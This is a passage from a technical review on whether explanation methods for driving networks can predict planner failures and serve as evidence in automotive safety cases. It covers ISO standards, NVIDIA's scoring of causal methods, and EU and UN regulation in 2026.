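| The same statistics from RISE maps | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Number and layout of visible objects | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Ten other facts about the scene | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Those ten facts and the map statistics | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.78 on scenes that the researchers had not used to fit the models, so the signal is real and does not just reflect how crowded the street was. The signal was weaker but still present with RISE, the random-masking method that D-RISE extends to detectors, which gave an average AUROC of 0.67. RISE also did worse on the deletion and insertion tests of faithfulness, so more faithful maps may give better warnings of failure.

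But the best single statistic differed between planners. Entropy was the best for BridgeAD and UniAD, yet its correlation with GenAD's path error was only 0.04. Engineers would have to fit the alarm to each new planner, which would require known failures.

The comparison with the ten scene facts, which include the car's speed and the number of approaching vehicles, is less convincing for GenAD. Together the facts scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, although speed alone scored 0.65. A well-fitted model should do at least as well as its best input on the data used to fit it, so something probably went wrong with this baseline. For UniAD, the car's speed alone had a correlation of 0.40 with path error, higher than the three map statistics combined. Combining the maps with the ten facts raised the correlation to 0.48, so the maps added information.

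The test used recordings, so the car never followed the planned paths. If UniAD planned to drift towards a parked van, the next images still came from a car that a human was steering safely past it. Had the planner been driving, it could have corrected itself half a second later or made things worse, and other drivers could have moved out of the way. A predicted collision is an overlap between a plan and a recorded position, and a path that differs from the human driver's may be just as safe. ThirdEye's test was better in this respect because the network's mistakes took the simulated car off the track.

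### Most alarms would be false

AUROC compares one moment of each kind, so it takes no account of how rare failures are. A value of 0.77 is roughly what one would expect from an alarm that catches 70% of failures and also sounds in 30% of ordinary moments. If 1% of moments precede a failure, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.01}{0.70 \times 0.01 + 0.30 \times 0.99} \approx 2.3\%$$

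In 100,000 moments, the alarm would catch 700 of the 1,000 that precede a failure and sound falsely 29,700 times. With one check per second, it would sound about 18 times a minute. For half of the alarms to be correct without missing more failures, engineers would have to cut false alarms from 30% to 0.7% of ordinary moments.

A failure rate of 1% is also far too high for a car on the road. If that 1% counts the three seconds before each failure, the car fails every five minutes. If instead one moment in 100,000 precedes a failure, only about one alarm in 43,000 is real.

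ThirdEye's target of false alarms in 5% of normal windows would produce three a minute in normal driving. If 1% of windows preceded a failure and ThirdEye caught 99% of those failures, one alarm in six would be real. The target for the ensembles was 0.1%, or about one false alarm every 17 minutes. If they caught 94% of failures at the same failure rate, nine alarms in ten would be real. That assumes the ensembles meet their target in practice, and in the most extreme weather only 42% of the five-network ensemble's alarms were real.

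False alarms matter less if nobody has to react to them immediately. On held-out scenes, Yang and colleagues flagged the tenth of moments with the highest predicted path error, and 40% to 42% of these were among the tenth with the highest actual error. Random selection would have given 10%. An engineer could use such a list to choose which recordings to review. But if a human was driving, the engineer can compare the planned path with the driver's, so the maps would be most useful for drives in which the planner was in control.

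### Computing time and simpler monitors

Yang and colleagues' method took from 174 seconds per moment for GenAD to 1,270 seconds (about 21 minutes) for UniAD, and they acknowledge that it can't run in real time. ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles on an ordinary processor, which works out at 0.3 to 1.9 seconds per image, depending on the size of the ensemble. VisualBackProp and ODAM are fast enough for a moving car, so *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* (Keser, 2023) is too sweeping in describing slowness as a general limitation of explanation methods. But nobody has shown that the maps from VisualBackProp or ODAM warn of a modern planner's failures.

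An ensemble of five small steering networks needs only 2.5 milliseconds per image. Five copies of a planner the size of UniAD would take much more computation to train and run, so maps from a single planner might compete with an ensemble of that size if they were faster. Yang and colleagues did not compare their alarm with an ensemble. They also left out anything computed from the planned path, such as its curvature, because it would be too close to the risk they wanted to predict. That makes sense for studying what maps contain, but a car's software has the planned path and could check with almost no extra computation whether it passes close to a detected object, so an engineer would want to know what the maps add to that check.

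Neither kind of check catches objects the detector missed. Keser points out that a checker running alongside a detector starts only when the detector reports something, so it can catch false detections but not missed pedestrians. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) addresses these misses with a monitor that uses internal representations instead of an explanation map and treats a missed safety-critical object as an anomaly to detect.

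## Do post-hoc explanations count as evidence in a safety case?

Before a car goes on the road, an assessor has to decide whether its safety case is sound. Most of a safety case consists of narrower claims that support the main one, such as the claim that the car detects pedestrians at dusk. Whether an explanation of the perception network counts as evidence depends on which part of such a claim it is meant to support.

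### From a hazard to the evidence

In an essay for *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019, edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel), Markus Borg, a software engineer at the Swedish research institute RISE, outlines how carmakers analyse hazards. Engineers list the hazards, judge how probable, acceptable and controllable each one is, look for root causes, and write safety requirements to reduce the risk. They then link every requirement to the software that implements it and the tests that check it, and Borg calls these links the backbone of the safety case.

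In the dusk example, the hazard is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in poor light. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres in the half second before its brakes act and another 14 metres while braking hard. The requirement might therefore be that the perception network detects any pedestrian in the car's path from at least 25 metres away. The requirement also needs a limit on failures, such as one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters.

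| Part of the safety case | Content for pedestrians at dusk | Possible use of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Root causes | Dark clothing, glare from headlights, too few dusk images in training | Clusters of failures or counterfactuals may suggest causes |
| Requirement | Detection from 25 metres, at most one miss in 10,000 encounters | None |
| Training data | Dusk images with and without street lighting | A saliency map may reveal a cue that holds only in this data |
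| Tests | Share of pedestrians missed in recordings and on a test track | Altered images can show whether detection depends on the person |
| Monitoring after release | Reports of missed pedestrians | Investigators can look for the cause of a miss |

An explanation can weaken the claim more easily than it can support it. Suppose nearly all the pedestrians in the dusk test images stand under street lamps. An engineer darkens the lamp in one image, keeps the pedestrian as visible as before, and the detector no longer finds the pedestrian. Anyone can repeat that experiment, and a single clear result is a reason to doubt the test score. A thousand saliency maps that highlight the pedestrians would be much weaker evidence for the claim, because maps can highlight them even when the network relies on something else.

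### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, sets the overall structure of the safety case, but it was not written with neural networks in mind. Borg points out that some of the techniques it requires, such as source code review, do not carry over directly to a network's weights.

ISO 21448 (SOTIF) is closer to the problem, since a network that misses a pedestrian at dusk may have no fault in the ordinary sense. According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, it requires a measurable acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard. It also contains the most direct request for an explanation. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports that the standard recommends analysing how interpretable the machine-learning software is, to show that its decisions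 rest on relevant data and not on artefacts. Engineers can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion. For example, a manufacturer could fail the network if darkening the street lamps makes it miss more than a certain share of the pedestrians it had detected.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds a model of how AI causes harm. Priyadershi and colleagues describe it as a chain: a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness, which produces an AI error that can spread through the system. For example, low light at dusk exposes the network's weakness with dark clothing, so it misses a pedestrian and the car doesn't brake. Manufacturers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 have to identify the errors, faults and weaknesses in such chains. The document also lists explainability as a safety-related property and counterfactual analysis as one possible technique.

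ISO/PAS 8800 takes the hazard analysis and requirements for the whole car as its starting point, as Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) note in *What's Really Different with AI?*. It does not cover how to relate the network's errors to the safety of the car, so engineers still have to work out how many pedestrians the network can miss before the car is no longer safe enough.

AMLAS, guidance published by the University of York in 2021, describes six stages for building a safety argument for a machine-learning component, from defining the component's safety role to using it in the car. Priyadershi and colleagues derive some requirements for explanation from AMLAS, including a way to locate a fault after an incident, but observe that such documents generally describe the outcome without prescribing a method.

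These four documents have some legal weight, although none is a law, because product laws typically require manufacturers to work to the state of the art, which standards help to define. Nolte and colleagues write that manufacturers need compelling arguments for why a related standard does not apply to their system.

### The case for including explanations

Borg's essay "Explainability First!" starts with an assessor following the link from a requirement to whatever implements it. In ordinary software, that link leads to readable code, but the link from "detect pedestrians at dusk" leads to a network that may have hundreds of millions of weights. Borg asks whether that second link should end at the code that runs the network, its architecture, its weights, or particular training images. He expects that assessors may want several of these, because safety evidence is usually meant to be complete.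 He also argues that networks will inevitably fail sometimes and that nobody can analyse when, so engineers have to find ways to explain why a network is safe before anyone can certify it.

This is a good argument that a safety case needs some understanding of the network, but a weaker one for any particular method, and Borg recommends none. A saliency map or a counterfactual explains the network's output for one image, but an explanation of why the network is safe would have to cover all the pedestrians it may need to detect at dusk.

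Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, all of whom knew something about both certification and explanation methods. The experts said explanations had helped them find errors, check during development whether a model was plausible, and understand their data.

The experts disagreed about whether explanations should play a role in certification. Some, especially those who had used explanations successfully, reasoned that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a tool that finds defects early should be part of it. Many of them added that it would provide only a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal proofs. Others expected explanations to have little influence, either because performance thresholds are already enough or because explanations of complex systems are too complicated and unreliable.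 Almost all the experts thought that explainability cannot truly be measured, at least not without user studies.

Two of them raised a problem specific to post-hoc explanations. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, and they assume that the evidence itself is correct. But a manufacturer can submit a false explanation in good faith. Fresz and colleagues add that a manufacturer acting in bad faith could produce almost any explanation it liked. Either the manufacturer has to guarantee that the explanation is correct, which is hardly possible at present, or the certifier has to learn enough about the method to check it.

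The interviews are useful because they record the reasons behind the participants' opinions, but they don't show how widespread those opinions are. The researchers found the participants through their own professional networks and argue that further interviews would have added little because the opinions converged. But the opinions may have converged only because the participants came from the same networks.

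One expert's remark suggests a more ambitious role for explanations, which is to show how far test results generalize. Testers of ordinary software usually assume that a result for one input carries over to a whole class of similar inputs. For a neural network, nobody knows which inputs count as similar. A detector may find a pedestrian in a grey coat and miss one in a brown coat at the same distance. If engineers could establish that the network finds people at dusk by their outline, they would know which test results carry over to which new situations. That would be very useful in a safety case, but it requires a faithful explanation that covers many images, and nobody has yet produced one for a camera network.

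### Judging the car by its behaviour

Engineers can instead judge a car by what it does, putting it through scenarios, counting its failures and continuing to collect data after its release. Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz and the truck maker MAN, argue that much of the difficulty in making automated cars safe comes from the open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation, rather than from neural networks. Even a detector made entirely of readable rules could lack a rule for electric scooters.

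Nolte and colleagues also stress that safety is a property of the whole system. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds the same pedestrian in the next may do no harm, and even a perfect detection doesn't help if the car brakes too late. They count the lack of explainability among the problems specific to AI. But even solving it completely would leave the uncertainty about the outside world.

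The behavioural evidence for the dusk claim is a matter of counting. If the network misses a fraction $p$ of pedestrians, and the encounters are independent, the probability of $n$ encounters without a miss is $(1 - p)^n$. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below one in 10,000, engineers need

$$(1 - 0.0001)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad n \approx 30{,}000$$

encounters in a row without a miss. An explanation of one frame adds nothing to this count, however accurate it is. It may be perfectly true that the network recognised one pedestrian by her outline, and the same network may still miss one outline in fifty.

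The failure count is good evidence only if the 30,000 encounters resemble the ones the car will have later. If they all took place on lit city streets, they are poor evidence about country roads. Retraining changes the network, so strictly speaking the count starts again. If an explanation revealed that the network relies on street lamps, engineers could collect encounters on unlit roads and count the failures there. The explanation would then improve the test programme, and the safety case could rest on the test results alone.

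Field data can fill some of the gaps, but only if somebody collects it. Antonio Avenoso, head of the European Transport Safety Council, argues in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (2026) that Europe has loosened its rules for assisted driving without improving its safety monitoring to match. His opinion piece is about cars that still have a driver, but inadequate monitoring would affect any approval that relies on learning from failures after release.

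Two of the experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed also gave reasons to judge AI by results. One, with a background in neuroscience, said that people justify their intuitive decisions afterwards, and that these justifications differ from their real motives. If so, a demand for true explanations would set a standard that human drivers could not meet. The other suggested that certification might have to become more utilitarian and permit AI in traffic if it can be expected to reduce deaths and injuries. But the comparison with human drivers is limited, because an examiner can assume that a learner driver recognises people at dusk much as other people do, and cannot assume this of a network.

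### NVIDIA's scoring system

Priyadershi and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, object that most explanation methods produce the wrong type of output for a safety case. SHAP, for example, ranks features, and even a better ranking would not meet a standard that requires a chain of cause and effect.

To apply this idea, they read ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS and derived 19 criteria. They assigned these to seven stages of a car's life: four to hazard identification, two to safety requirements, three to data management, one to model development, two to verification, three to monitoring while driving, and four to incident investigation. They then scored six classes of methods. SHAP, Grad-CAM and counterfactuals were three of them. The others were:

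- structural causal models, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects and equations for the size of each effect
- causal tracing, which tries to follow an effect back to its cause
- chain-of-causation traces, the written reasons that some driving models output along with a path

A method gets two points for each criterion that its type of output satisfies, one for each that it partly satisfies, and none for the rest.

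For each stage, they compare the best causal method with the best of the rest. Let $C$ be the stage's set of criteria, $\sigma(m)$ the points of method $m$, $K$ the two causal classes (structural causal models and causal tracing) and $N$ the other four. The gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max_{m \in K} \sigma(m) - \max_{m \in N} \sigma(m)}{2|C|}$$

Hazard identification has four criteria, so a method can earn up to eight points. The output should contain a directed chain from a condition to the hazardous behaviour, the size of the effect, a way to rule out confounding, and a list of triggering conditions. (Confounding would occur if missed pedestrians seemed to result from dusk but really resulted from wet roads that happened to be common at dusk.) Structural causal models satisfy all four and get eight points. Counterfactuals do best among the four non-causal classes but get only three points,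 partly because each one shows only a single path from a condition to an output. The gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{8 - 3}{8} = 62.5\%$$

Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary wherever the gap is at least 30%. Data management and incident investigation also qualify, with 50% each. At the other four stages, the causal methods have no advantage. The totals over all 19 criteria are:

| Method | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed | Points out of 38 |
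|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal models | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactuals | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Chain-of-causation traces | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

Under these rules, a manufacturer can use SHAP as evidence for safety requirements and verification, but Grad-CAM only for verification. The manufacturer could therefore include a Grad-CAM map with the test results for dusk, but could not use the map to show how low light leads to a collision.

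### The test on driving clips

Priyadershi and colleagues tried three of the six classes on a driving model that processes images and language and outputs a path. They altered 1,996 recorded clips in seven ways: brightening, darkening, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain, and a partly covered sensor. Applying each alteration at several strengths produced 79,840 records, including the unaltered clips. They measured how far each alteration moved the planned path.

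The outputs had the predicted types. SHAP produced ranked lists, the structural causal model produced a graph with about seven arrows, and the driving model produced written explanations. This confirms little, since anyone who knows the methods could have predicted it, and the researchers call it a sanity check. They scored Grad-CAM and counterfactuals without testing them.

The content of the outputs is more informative. In one clip, extra brightness moved the path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible reasons. The causal model's diagnosis was a symptom further along the chain, and the written reasons did not change. Across similar silent failures, SHAP ranked the true alteration among its top five reasons in 52.9% of cases.

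The causal model detected effects of brightness, darkness and noise on the path, but missed those of fog, motion blur, rain and the covered sensor. With a looser statistical threshold, it also detected the effect of fog. A simple comparison of altered and unaltered clips showed an effect for all seven. The researchers correctly identified the responsible alteration from its later effects 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always named the most common one (30.8%).

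In this test, SHAP and the causal model analysed a table listing alterations, properties of the planned paths and facts about the scenes, not the network's own processing. The test therefore provides no direct evidence about saliency maps or counterfactuals computed from camera images.

### How far the scoring can be trusted

The verdicts depend on what "causal" means. Priyadershi and colleagues use the term in Judea Pearl's sense, which distinguishes three levels of questions: what tends to occur together, what happens if somebody changes something, and what would have happened if things had been different. In this sense, SHAP and Grad-CAM address only the first and lowest level. But engineers also call an account causal when it gives well-argued reasons for a failure, and an experienced team can write such an account without a structural causal model. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge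 that other readings of the standards would produce criteria that favour no particular method.

Their own data show that an engineer can answer a causal question with a simple experiment. They added the fog themselves and changed nothing else in the clip, so any average change in the path is an effect of the fog, even though they describe the comparison of altered and unaltered clips as correlational. The comparison answers Pearl's second kind of question about this driving model for all seven alterations. Counterfactual images and occlusion work on the same principle. They can establish one link in the chain, from a change in the image to a change in the output, and engineers can establish the remaining links by other means, since no rule requires a single method to establish them all.

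The scores also don't measure correctness. A structural causal model whose arrows all point the wrong way would still get eight out of eight for hazard identification. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that the right type of output is necessary but not sufficient, and that a method with the wrong type can be more useful in practice for finding what to investigate.

They did the scoring themselves and have proposed that outside raters repeat it. The result for hazard identification is fairly robust to small disagreements. Giving counterfactuals one more point on two of the four criteria would leave a gap of 37.5%, but one more point on three of them would reduce it to 25%, below the threshold.

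Priyadershi and colleagues also argue from the premise that engineers choose methods by popularity and that SHAP is the most popular. They base this on a review of 84 papers by Kuznietsov and colleagues, but the review's survey of methods describes seven papers that used Grad-CAM and only three that used SHAP. Attention weights were also common. The complaint still holds, because Grad-CAM got half as many points as SHAP.

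The scoring does not cover model translation. An example would be a decision tree that predicts whether the network will miss a pedestrian, based on conditions such as light and distance. Under the same rules, this tree would probably also get three points for hazard identification. It would meet the criterion for listing triggering conditions. It would partly meet the criterion for a directed chain, because its branches lead from conditions to an output but may reflect only correlations. It would fail the other two criteria because it shows neither the size of an effect on the real network nor whether a confounder produced it.

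Something close to such a tree already exists. Kuznietsov and colleagues list ten papers on surrogate models. The only one about perception uses a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict an object detector's score from facts about the surroundings, and Shapley values to show which facts mattered. Engineers could use a model like this to decide, for example, that dusk needs more testing. As with any surrogate, proving something about the trees would not prove it about the detector.

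### What the law requires in December 2026

In the EU, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Regulation 2022/1426 sets the binding rules for automated driving and is Europe's first type-approval framework for such systems. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines how the regulation deals with systems that nobody can fully inspect.

Eriksson starts from three kinds of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell described: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge among those affected, and the complexity of the algorithms. Eriksson adds a fourth, which is that some behaviour emerges only when a car interacts with an open environment. Post-hoc explanations mainly address the complexity of the algorithms. The fourth kind of opacity would remain even if everyone could understand the network.

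According to Eriksson, the regulation responds by limiting the conditions in which the car may drive itself, testing the whole system's behaviour in scenarios instead of examining how single components work, and relying increasingly on road tests and surveillance after the sale. The dusk claim could therefore be addressed without knowing how the network recognises people. An approval could exclude driving in poor light, or testers could check whether the car stops for a dummy crossing the road at dusk.

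Eriksson criticises the result because approval never resolves the uncertainty, and the public become subjects in an experiment that continues on the road. This is a reason to want more knowledge before approval. Post-hoc explanations might supply some of it if they reveal risks that the scenario tests miss, but no study has yet shown that they do so for a car submitted for approval.

New United Nations rules will put more weight on the safety case. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They come in two versions, a UN Regulation for countries that use type approval and a global technical regulation that also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States.

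The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. The EU can then adopt it, since EU type-approval law incorporates such regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules (European Commission, 2025).

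Under the draft global regulation on automated driving systems, manufacturers will have to submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, show that their simulations and tests are credible, and report serious occurrences after release (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the global version sets no single performance figure.

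None of these accounts mentions a duty to explain the outputs of a perception network. The full text of the draft global regulation may go further than these summaries, since GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) reports that two industry associations proposed a clarification to its statement on artificial intelligence in December 2025. Regulators have discussed explanations of the safety target in more detail. The system has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the United Kingdom proposed in May 2026 that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply that level, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026).

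The UN working party had debated the transparency of AI for years. In September 2022, France's expert called transparency the basis for trust in AI and stressed that it must be possible to check that such systems work properly, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that, at another session, Russia's expert argued that regulators should set no requirements for AI because it is software and therefore a design feature. The safety-case approach is a compromise of sorts, since it prescribes no design but lets an assessor reject an argument that depends on an unexplained network. A manufacturer may include saliency maps or counterfactuals in the argument but would then have to defend them.

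The EU AI Act changes little for cars at present. As passed in 2024, it leaves motor vehicles under their own safety laws, so most of its duties for high-risk AI do not apply to them directly. However, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes future vehicle rules about AI safety components. One requirement is that a system be transparent enough for the people who deploy it to interpret its output. If the Commission turned this into a test for perception networks, it would need a way to decide when an explanation is good enough. The experts interviewed by Fresz and colleagues asked for clear metrics for this, although almost all of them doubted that anyone can truly measure explainability.
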